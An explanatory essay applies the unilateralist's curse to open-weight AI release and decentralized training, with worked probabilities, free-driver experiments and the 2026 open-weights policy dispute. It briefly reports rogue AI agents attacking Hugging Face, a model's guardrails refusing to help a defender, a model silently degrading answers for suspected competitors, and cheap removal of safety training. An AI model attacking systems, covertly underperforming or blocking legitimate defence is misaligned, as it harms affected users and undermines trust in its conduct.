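# The Unilateralist's Curse and Permissionless AI Training and Release

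## What are the unilateralist's curse and permissionless AI?

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an English settler with an estate at Barwon Park in Victoria, asked his family in England to send him rabbits to hunt. The ship *Lightning* landed 24 of them in Melbourne on Christmas Day. Within three years they numbered in the thousands, and their descendants then spread across Australia at about 100 kilometres a year. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared genetic data from 187 rabbits and traced the invasion to that one shipment. Of the 62 rabbits sampled from the Australian mainland, 57 belonged to a single genetic group, although they came from places thousands of kilometres apart. Rabbits still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year, despite long fences and the deliberate spread of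 a rabbit disease.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits as one example of a general problem, which it names the unilateralist's curse. The problem arises when several people or organisations can each take a step that affects everybody, and any one of them can take it alone. Each judges honestly whether the step would do more good than harm, but some judge it too favourably and others too harshly. Those who judge against it cannot stop the others, so the step is taken if even one of them judges in its favour. If the step is in fact a bad one, each additional person or organisation that could take it makes it more likely that somebody will mistake it for a good one.

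Bostrom and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all twenty. No nation is reckless or selfish, and their estimates need not favour action on average. The bias towards action arises because any nation can act alone, so the highest estimate determines the outcome. The average estimate in a group tends to lie near the truth, while the highest tends to lie above it, and further above it the larger the group. Bostrom and colleagues also express this relationship in a formal model. The reverse can happen when a project needs everyone's consent. For example, a veto in the United Nations Security Council lets the most pessimistic member decide.

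The rabbits only partly fit the unilateralist's curse. Austin reportedly thought that a few of them "could do little harm", and the damage fell on a great many people whom he had not consulted. But others shared his optimism, and they had seventy years of experience to support it. The University of Cambridge (2022), in *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, counts at least 90 importations of rabbits between 1788 and 1859, none of which became invasive. Those earlier animals were mostly domestic, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, whereas Austin's consignment included rabbits caught in the wild, and Alves and colleagues argue that this wild ancestry made the difference. So the release looks more like a mistake that most of his neighbours would also have made than like one man overruling a worried majority. It better illustrates another part of the problem, which is how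 much one small act can decide for everyone when nobody can undo it.

### Weights, training and release

The same question comes up with artificial intelligence because a modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for any input. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

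Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually to suit it to a particular job, such as drafting legal documents or working in a minority language. Because it starts from weights that somebody else has paid to train, it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. It can also undo safeguards, which are the training or filters that developers add to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers reversed the safety training of a large open model for less than $200 of computing.

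A developer who has trained a model can keep the weights and let people use the model, either free or for a fee. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the model runs on machines that the developer controls, and people send it requests through a chat application or from their own software. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that hosting a model lets the operator intervene in its use. The operator can monitor requests, limit their number and block a user at any time, but can't do this with a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

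The alternative is to publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Such a model has open weights, and "release" below means publishing them. Open source is a stronger term, which in software implies that others can see and rebuild the whole program. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. This hardly matters for the unilateralist's curse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

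A release cannot be undone once copies exist. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still get it from someone who stored it or posted it elsewhere. The operator of a hosted model can also correct a fault for every user at once, while a developer who has released weights can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more, because the developer cannot monitor or influence weights after they are downloaded. Because weights also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

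The curse is worse here because a release can't be undone. A developer who holds back can still release later, but once any developer releases, waiting is no longer an option for anyone. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also affects reversible actions, though less severely, because people waste effort undoing mistakes and the harm may occur before anyone notices it.

But releasing a model does not mean that everyone can run it. Solaiman and colleagues found that even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Buying those chips would cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Most people would rent the hardware instead, or use a smaller model. Some of the small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, derived from its larger ones run on a personal computer.

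### What is open to anyone today

Permissionless means that anyone can take part and no one can refuse them. People use the word loosely for AI, and it matters a lot whether they mean contributing computing power to a training run, modifying a model that has already been released, or publishing weights.

Open contribution is the newest of these. Training normally takes place in one data centre under one owner, but several groups have spread it over the internet, with each participant supplying some of the hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable machines could join or leave at will. Two earlier efforts, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, had accepted only approved participants. In the Covenant run, each participant trained a copy of the model for a while and then uploaded a compressed summary of the changes. A program called a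 validator tested how much each contribution improved the model and selected the ones to combine. Every participant then updated to the same new version.

"Anyone" needs qualifying even here. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which is data-centre equipment. The validator could also leave a participant's work out of any round, so joining did not guarantee influence over the result. The organisers made the large decisions themselves. They settled the model's design and training data, carried out the final fine-tuning and published the weights under a permissive licence. Whether a participant could have published the model without them depends on who holds a complete copy, which is a separate question from who may join.

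*What is Agora?*, by the research company Pluralis, describes a system with a lower threshold. Pluralis organises training runs on home graphics cards, rented cloud machines and small operators' equipment, with each device holding one stage of the model. Its September 2026 run, which it describes as a systems test, produced a model with 13 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size). Covenant-72B had 72 billion, and scored 67.1% on a broad multiple-choice examination, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That is impressive for a model trained over ordinary internet connections, but it is far behind the best models of 2026, many of which anyone can already download. For now, permissionless training therefore adds little to what is available, no matter who decides to publish the result.

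Far more people can modify a released model. They need a copy of the weights, some skill and some hardware, and the hardware can be modest if the model is small or the change is narrow. In practice, they don't need anyone's consent. Licences may forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that developers have only limited means of enforcing them. By contrast, customers can fine-tune a hosted model only if the developer offers that service, and the developer can withdraw it.

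Anyone who has a model's complete weights can publish them, including people who have downloaded the model or made a new version of it. By July 2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than 200,000 models that generate text. But only a few well-funded organisations can be the first to publish a powerful model, unless someone steals the weights and publishes them before they do. (Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.) These organisations disagree about whether to publish weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones, though OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. On the ranking that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, the four strongest models were closed and the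 next four were open.

So the number of people who could act alone is small for the first release of a very capable model, but very large for anything done with the model afterwards.

### Two claims about openness

Critics of open release say that it leaves the decision to whichever actor is most willing to take risks. Özcan and colleagues worry that when one developer considers a model too dangerous to release, another can publish it after minimal evaluation. They found no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model, and wide variation in developers' safety practices. If that is right, the caution of careful developers protects nobody and only changes who releases the model.

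Defenders of openness also worry about a single actor deciding for everyone, but they have a different actor in mind and see openness as the protection against it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares the present with the early web, when one company tried to own the "front door" and an open community prevented it. By Mozilla's account, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. Pluralis goes further and argues that releases by large companies do not solve the problem. Its founder complains in *A Third Path* that open AI depends on rich corporations giving weights away, and that outsiders have no part in making the next model. Pluralis proposes that many participants train and serve models, which it says the collective should own.

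The two claims are largely about different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Critics are concerned with the decision to make a capability available to everyone, including people who would misuse it. Defenders are concerned with who controls a model once others depend on it, including who may use it, at what price and under whose rules. Both claims can be true of the same release. When a company publishes its weights, it gives up control over how people use them, but it also decides for every other developer and the public that the capability will be available.

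Pluralis's complaint also suggests an argument against its own position. If only a few corporations can release a leading model, there are few potential unilateralists, and the curse is small at that level. Training networks that let thousands of people produce such models would weaken the corporations' hold, but they could also greatly increase the number of actors able to release one, depending on how the network is built.

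### Optimism, risk tolerance and self-interest

People usually state the critics' claim in terms of the most "risk-tolerant" actor, but the original argument is narrower. Suppose that ten developers have comparable models and nine of them hold back. The tenth might publish because it wrongly thinks serious misuse is very unlikely. It might instead agree with the others that the chance of serious misuse is, say, one in a hundred, but think the benefits justify the risk. Or it might accept that publishing will do the public more harm than good and publish anyway, because a popular open model will bring it customers.

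Only the optimist's case is the unilateralist's curse as Bostrom and colleagues define it. In their model, every actor wants what is best for all, there is a fact about whether the step would be good, and the actors disagree only because each judges this with some error. Honestly sharing better evidence can correct such errors, but it would not change the mind of the risk-tolerant developer, who has the same estimate as everyone else. Saying that this developer releases "too much" assumes that someone else's risk tolerance should set the limit, and that requires an argument about whose. When Bengio and colleagues weigh the benefits of open models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, they likewise write that the balance depends on the decision-maker's risk tolerance.

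Another difference is that self-interest can bias even a single actor. A company that keeps the gains from a release while others bear the harm will release too readily even if it is the only company in the world. An honest actor working alone may as easily be too cautious as too bold, and a bias towards release appears only when there are several honest actors and any one of them can go ahead. Self-interest also limits the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose, the principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less ready to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They address it to those who act out of concern for the common good, and a company without that concern has no reason to follow it.

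In real cases, motives are mixed. Austin thought the rabbits were harmless, but he also imported them for sport, according to the Australian National University (ANU), as fellow landowner Thomas Holt had. Bostrom and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with Security Council vetoes. Some vetoes presumably reflect national interests and others a sincere disagreement about what would be best, but governments often defend them by appealing to the common good. A developer that publishes its weights may gain users and also sincerely believe that the release is safe, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which consideration mattered more. Clear evidence of the curse itself would be a developer that assessed the danger in good faith, released the model when its peers had held back, and turned out to have underestimated the harm.

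## How does the chance of a mistaken release grow with the number of actors?

Bostrom and colleagues' formal model gives the probability that at least one of several well-meaning actors will mistakenly take a harmful step, such as publishing a dangerous AI model.

### The formula and its numbers

Bostrom and colleagues write V* for the true value of the step, counting its effects on everybody. If V* is negative, the step should not happen. Nobody can observe V* directly, so each of the N actors forms an estimate, which equals V* plus an error d. The function F describes how large the errors tend to be: F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. An actor goes ahead when its estimate is above zero. If V* is −1, that takes an error of more than 1, and in general it takes an error of more than −V*. The probability that any given actor wrongly goes ahead is therefore

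p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the probability that it holds back is 1 − p. If the errors are independent, so that one actor's error tells you nothing about another's, all N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error, so at V* = −1 the release's net harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it. A single actor wrongly publishes in 15.9% of such cases. With four equally careful actors, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. It rises to 58% with five and 82% with ten.

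The same formula gives these results for more harmful releases:

| True value V* | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 58% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |

When there are only a few actors, the worst releases are unlikely, because it takes a very large error to mistake them for good ones. While p is small, P rises almost in proportion to N. A release at V* = −3 has less than a 1% chance with five actors but about 74% with a thousand. For mildly harmful releases, the first few actors account for most of the risk. With twenty actors the chance is already 97%, so a twenty-first adds little.

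Only a few organisations can be the first to publish a leading model, but very many people can modify it afterwards. The number of actors, N, should include only those who consider taking the harmful step. Thousands of people fine-tune models to write better legal documents or to speak another language, and they should not be counted as extra chances of the same mistake.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, includes a proof that P approaches certainty as N grows, with one exception. If errors have a maximum size and the harm is greater than that maximum, nobody makes a big enough mistake, so the number of actors makes no difference. The normal distribution has no maximum. The bottom row of the table therefore depends on how often people make errors three times the typical size, which is hard to know for judgements about AI. The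 top row depends less on how often such large errors occur.

The working paper also considers actors who lean towards caution. Suppose everybody's estimate is one unit too pessimistic on average. A release at V* = −1 then looks to them like one at V* = −2, so the second row of the table applies, and the chance of a mistaken release is 11% with five actors and still 90% with a hundred. General caution can offset the curse in a small group, but not in a large enough one. If everybody is one unit too optimistic, a single actor gets the decision wrong half the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this optimism as a separate problem, since it exists even when only one actor can act.

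### The highest estimate and the average

Economists have long known of a similar effect in auctions, called the winner's curse. When several companies bid for land with an unknown amount of oil under it, the company with the highest estimate bids the most and wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much, and it is likely to have overpaid by more when there are more bidders. The same selection occurs when developers decide whether to publish, because in both cases the most favourable estimate determines what happens.

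A company that overpays for land loses its own money, and experienced bidders learn to bid below their estimates. But a developer that publishes a harmful model may bear little of the harm and may never find out how much there was, so it has less opportunity to learn similar caution. Even so, Bostrom and colleagues show that actors could in principle correct for the curse by requiring a more favourable estimate before they act.

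Adding people makes a decision worse when any one of them can act alone, but it can improve a decision made by majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. The majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the obverse of this result. Averaging estimates lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, but when anyone can release, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which has the largest error on the optimistic side.

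The same actors can produce both effects, depending on how many of them must agree to a release. At V* = −1, each actor has a 15.9% chance of wrongly favouring release. With five actors, the chance that at least three favour it is about 3%, and the chance that at least one does is 58%. With eleven equally well-informed actors, the chance of a mistaken majority falls to about 0.4%, while the chance that at least one actor makes the mistake rises to 85%.

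The error in the highest estimate grows slowly with the number of actors. On average, the highest estimate is about 1.5 standard deviations above the truth with ten actors, 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand. This is why a mistaken release at V* = −3 becomes likely only when there are hundreds of actors. When a release would do good, overestimating its value is harmless or even useful, because at least one actor will almost certainly recognise that it is worthwhile.

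### When actors share their mistakes

So far we have assumed that each actor errs independently of the others. AI developers are unlikely to do so, because they read much of the same research and use many of the same tests. If a shared test fails to detect a dangerous ability, several developers may miss it.

Suppose there are ten developers at V* = −1, and half the variance of each one's error (the variance is the square of the standard deviation) comes from a common source, while the other half is the developer's own. Each developer is still wrong 15.9% of the time, but their mistakes now tend to coincide. If the common error is one standard deviation towards optimism, the chance that somebody publishes is 98%, and if it is one standard deviation towards pessimism, the chance is 8%. Averaged over every possible size of the common error, the chance is about 54%, compared with 82% for ten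 independent developers and roughly equal to the chance for four or five independent ones. With a hundred developers and half the variance still shared, the chance is 84%. If the developers shared their errors completely, it would stay at 15.9% however many there were.

Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make it less effective for developers to pool their estimates. If ten developers with independent errors acted on the average of their estimates, they would wrongly publish in fewer than one case in a thousand. If half the variance in their errors were shared, they would do so in about 9% of cases, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone has made. Austin's release of rabbits may have been such a case, since most of his neighbours would probably have approved of it.

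Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that Condorcet's two assumptions about voters, independence and competence, are fundamentally in tension. The same tension could arise among AI developers. The best way for them to judge a release more accurately is to study the available evidence about misuse, but they would then all be relying on the same evidence. Sharing evidence is still worthwhile if it makes their errors smaller as well as more alike. A widely used test is dangerous if it gives every developer the same false confidence.

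The figure of one half is only an illustration. Özcan and colleagues found that developers' safety practices vary widely, which suggests that much of the error is particular to each company. If so, the true figure lies in the wide range between the independent case and the fully shared one.

### Who can act, and how often

Another simplification is that all the actors are alike. If they differ, each has its own probability of error, and the chance that nobody publishes is the product of their chances of holding back. The least careful actor can then greatly increase the overall risk. Suppose that ten developers evaluate a release at V* = −1, with errors half the standard size. The chance of a mistaken release is 21%. Replacing one of them with a developer whose errors are twice the standard size raises it to 44%. Even if the other nine were infallible, the chance would still be 31%.

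People who are able to take an action may be more optimistic about it than informed people in general. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they once judged the action a bad idea and stopped developing the means. Closed AI companies are an exception, since they have chosen not to publish their weights but still could. But people who build open training networks presumably do so because they favour wide access, so the actors these networks add are likely to be more inclined to publish than the average expert.

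The actors are also easy to miscount. Bostrom and colleagues write that in the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Anyone who counted only the four governments would have missed the magazine. With AI, a count could similarly miss a developer that nobody was watching or someone who had stolen a model's weights.

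The chance of a mistaken release also grows over time, because a developer that holds a model back can reconsider next quarter. If five developers reviewed a release at V* = −1 every quarter, and made an independent error each time, they would make twenty decisions in a year and the chance of a release would be 97%. Even a single developer that reviewed the question ten times would have an 82% chance of releasing the model, the same as ten developers who each decided once.

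It is extreme, however, to assume that errors are independent each quarter, because the same people usually bring the same beliefs to the next meeting. If half the variance of the error persists from one review to the next, the chance of a mistaken release over ten reviews is 54%, the same as for the ten developers with shared errors above. New evidence may also make later judgements more accurate, and the risk itself can change. A release that would have been dangerous in January may add little risk in December if comparable models have become available.

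Someone who decides to keep information secret may later reveal it if circumstances change, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did in an example from Bostrom and colleagues. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell no one, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, though Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that he was wrong to speak.

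### Private gain and the free driver

These calculations leave out private gain. Bostrom and colleagues note in their working paper that self-interested actors can overestimate an action's value to themselves, much as well-meaning actors overestimate its value to everyone. But if an action benefits the actor and harms others, a self-interested actor can take it without making any mistake, and better evidence does not prevent the harm.

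If the release is again worth −1 to the public but developers' errors shrink to a quarter of their former size, an honest developer's chance of wrongly publishing falls from 15.9% to about 3 in 100,000. For a developer that also counts a private gain of 1.5 in full, the release is worth 0.5 overall. The same reduction in errors raises this developer's chance of publishing from 69% to 98%, because it can tell more reliably that it would benefit.

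In the extreme case nobody makes any mistakes, and the outcome can still be bad for nearly everyone. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, works this out for solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. He cites rough estimates of about $8 billion a year, which even a medium-sized economy could afford. In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling and loses something for every unit above or below it. Since cooling costs next to nothing, any country that wants more can add it. The process stops only when the country that wants the most is satisfied:

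y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here y is the amount the world gets and x₁ to xₙ are the amounts that the n countries prefer. Weitzman calls the country with the highest preference the free driver, in contrast to the free rider, who enjoys a public good and lets others pay for it. If five equally populous countries prefer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units, all of them get 10. The best amount in Weitzman's model depends on how bad overshooting is relative to undershooting. It is the median, 2, if the two are equally bad, and 1 if each excess unit is three times as bad as each missing unit.

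Weitzman assumes that other countries cannot easily undo the cooling. If they could reverse it freely, his model would have no definite outcome, because each country would keep undoing what the others had done. A release of weights meets his condition because it is also hard to undo. His assumption that acting costs almost nothing fits less well, because training a leading model is expensive, even if publishing it is cheap, and a company that publishes its weights may lose customers for hosted access. The free driver therefore better describes somebody who modifies an existing open model than most companies that train new ones, unless the company expects to gain from the release. Weitzman also allows that the amount of cooling the free driver chooses might be better for society than none, and the same could be true of a release.

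### Experiments with the free driver

Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering on a scale that would test Weitzman's prediction, so economists have tested it with games. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues ran six sessions of 24 students each at the University of Bologna. The students worked in teams of two, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. Teams first played ten rounds in pairs, then fifteen rounds in groups of six teams. In each group of six, two teams had an ideal total of 2 units, two of 6 and two of 10.

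In every round, each team received 150 tokens and chose how many units to produce. Each unit cost its producer 4 tokens, and every team lost 10 tokens for each unit by which the group's total differed from that team's ideal. Teams with an ideal of 10 therefore earned more by producing until the total reached 10, although a total of 6 would have earned the group the most. The groups of six produced 9.8 units on average, and the teams that wanted 10 produced 86% of them. Groups earned 82% of what they would have earned with a total of 6. The teams that wanted the most units earned about 65% more than those that wanted the fewest.

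In half of the sessions, teams could also produce negative units to cancel what others had done. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but the groups earned only 34% of the possible amount because teams spent tokens cancelling each other's efforts and guessed badly at what the others would do. The total was zero or below in 23% of cases and 15 or more in 16%. Being able to counteract a free driver therefore corrected the average but made nearly everyone poorer. AI has no exact equivalent, because a released model cannot be withdrawn. The nearest is probably spending on defences against misuse, which need not cancel the benefits of a release in the same way.

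*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) repeated the game with 192 students at the University of Wyoming, who decided individually in groups of three and met new partners each round. The average total was 10.01 units, close to the predicted 10, but individuals followed the theory less closely. The students who wanted 10 units produced only 6.40 of them, and the others, who should have produced nothing according to the theory, supplied the rest.

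In one version of their game, which resembles AI releases more closely, the highest single contribution set the level for the group and smaller contributions were wasted. Similarly, what the public can do with open models depends mostly on the most capable one available. The average level in this version was 9.48, again far above the best level of 6, and the participants who wanted 10 produced 9.11 on average. People seem to behave more like free drivers when they cannot count on others to do part of the work.

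In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues let participants offer to pay the free driver to hold back. The effect was modest, especially in larger groups, although in theory such payments should solve the problem.

These experiments are good evidence that people will impose their preferred level on others when it is cheap and profitable to do so. They do not test the unilateralist's curse, because the participants knew exactly what every outcome would cost them and had no unknown value to misjudge. The participants were also students in Bologna playing for about 20 euros. A company with a reputation to protect might show more restraint, or less if the gain were large enough.

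### Where AI developers depart from the model

The mathematical assumption that fits AI best is that one actor is enough to cause a release. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, which is only partly true of a release. One company may test its model for months and train it to refuse dangerous requests, while another publishes a similar model with neither precaution. The difference matters for casual users but much less for determined ones, who can strip out the safeguards cheaply.

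A developer can also offer hosted access first, watch how people use the model, and decide later whether to release the weights. Developers who do this well will make smaller errors than those assumed in the formula, but each later review is another chance to make a mistake.

Finally, developers can see what the others are doing, whereas the basic calculation assumes that each actor decides without looking at the rest. A developer whose nine competitors have all held back a similar model has a reason to doubt its own favourable judgement. That reason is stronger if the competitors were afraid of misuse, because their restraint is then evidence about V*. If they held back because they make more money from hosted access, their restraint is almost no evidence about the danger, and the tenth developer may be right to ignore it.

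## Does decentralization prevent any single actor from deciding for everyone?

If careful developers all keep their best models private, a few companies will control technology that everyone else may come to depend on. Decentralists see this as a danger in itself. They want enough people to be able to train, modify and run AI that no company or government can decide for everyone else.

### The case for spreading power

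Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has developed this position in detail. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes his 2023 complaint that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power". In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) he proposes an alternative called decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving a central authority more power. Buterin thinks these aims support each other because people who can easily defend themselves can live without a strong ruler. Where attack is easy, he expects conflict and eventually rule by the strongest.

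His main objection to central control is that a central authority can cause the harm itself. He points out that governments funded the virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic (its origin is still disputed), and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. He considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

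Companies that organise open training runs apply the same reasoning to AI models. In *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, Nous Research rejects leaving superintelligence to "a few corporations and oligarchs". Prime Intellect (2024) promises that people who contribute computing power, money or code will share in owning and governing the models.

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, describes a more specific danger in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024). If schools everywhere adopted AI tutors built on a handful of models, a few companies would shape the answer when a student asks whether oligopolies are bad, in place of the many teachers, books and opinions that students learn from now. This would do little harm for questions such as how to integrate by parts. Long adds that governments can regulate the models trained in their own countries,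 but most of the people who use those models live elsewhere and never chose the rules.

Ben Brooks calls this kind of dependence "digital feudalism" in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He was responding to signs that OpenAI and Meta would publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed. If that became normal, he argues, small businesses and public agencies would have to automate their work with tools they could only rent. A hospital with its own copy of a model could test it for hidden faults, adapt it and keep patients' data on its own machines instead of trusting a closed provider's promise of privacy.

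In July 2026, officials in Washington were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, made the argument in a joint letter against such limits, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The signatories describe a small number of closed models as "single points of failure". Outsiders may be unable to detect a fault in such a model, and it would affect everyone who relies on the model at once. The signatories also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own.

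### What a controller can decide for others

Whoever owns the computers that run a model can decide who uses it and for what. Hugging Face discovered this in July 2026, when rogue AI agents from OpenAI attacked it. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the company first tried analysing the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails failed to identify Hugging Face as the defender. Hugging Face then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

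The owner also sets the price. Long doubts that power would spread even if competition made AI cheap, as many people expect. In his essay for Pluralis, he notes that kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 over the thirty years in which Standard Oil built its monopoly. Buyers gained from the lower price, so the example is more relevant to who holds power than to overcharging.

A model's owner also controls its behaviour and may change it without telling users. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski gives an example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). Anthropic had a policy that let its model silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision.

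Finally, the owner can end access. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool, and proposed 12 November 2026 as the cut-off date. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Governments can also cut off access through the owner. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts how a dispute between Anthropic and the White House over a security flaw led to export controls, which took the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

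None of this would have stopped someone from using a model they had already downloaded. Spreading computers across different places does not by itself spread control over them. Microsoft and Google are linking huge data centres in different places, but each company would still own its whole system, as Epoch AI point out in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) instead want many small participants to each train one part of a model, because they think whoever controls the largest chip clusters controls the most advanced AI.

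### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He objects to those with dangerous capabilities, which developers can hardly monitor after release and cannot withdraw.

Amodei also disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and biology worries him most. A software fix can often reach millions of computers within days. But he fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example of a best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid vaccines.

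Neither side has shown whether the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The signatories rely largely on the record of open-source software, which is a poor guide to viruses. Amodei's fear is plausible, and he wants testing before release to settle the matter. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can withhold, but it is a single case, and a provider that knew who Hugging Face was might have met the same need. Brooks's 2025 claim that the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage no longer looks true, at least for hacking.

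Scott Alexander takes a middle position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thinks open weights may decide whether people enter an age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", but doubts they can stay legal. He expects criminals to use open models for expensive hacks or small biological attacks, after which governments will ban them. He also thinks developers of closed models will have time to warn of some dangers, because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones. A ban would not remove the copies people already had, so it would come in time only if the first serious harm came from a model much weaker than the most dangerous one already released. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is rare enough, and AI progress fast enough, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

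Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* notes that cloud companies and Palantir gain when customers deploy models independently. Prime Intellect, which began as a project for collective ownership, has raised $130 million from investors including Nvidia and reports more than $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Intel Capital. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios reports that it reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and is preparing to go public. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on companies that train their models on a rival's outputs at industrial scale. AI Central observes that both would protect Anthropic's investment. But OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, and they signed the letter within days.

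Each side has reasons to exaggerate, so its concessions to the other deserve extra weight. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

### Which decisions can differ from user to user

Open weights let people make some decisions separately. One hospital can pay for hosted access while another runs its own copy, and two schools can choose tutors with different views on oligopolies. But other decisions have the same outcome for everyone, and decentralization leaves those to whoever acts first. If one developer releases a model that can break into computer systems, criminals everywhere can get it, whatever other developers and the public would have preferred.

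| Decision | Can it differ from user to user? | Who decides once the weights are open? |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Yes | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware |
| What it costs | Yes | Competing hosts, or users who run it themselves |
| Which values and refusals it has | Mostly | Whoever modifies it or chooses a version |
| When access ends | Yes | Each person who holds a copy |
| Whether criminals can get a dangerous capability | No | The first developer to release it |

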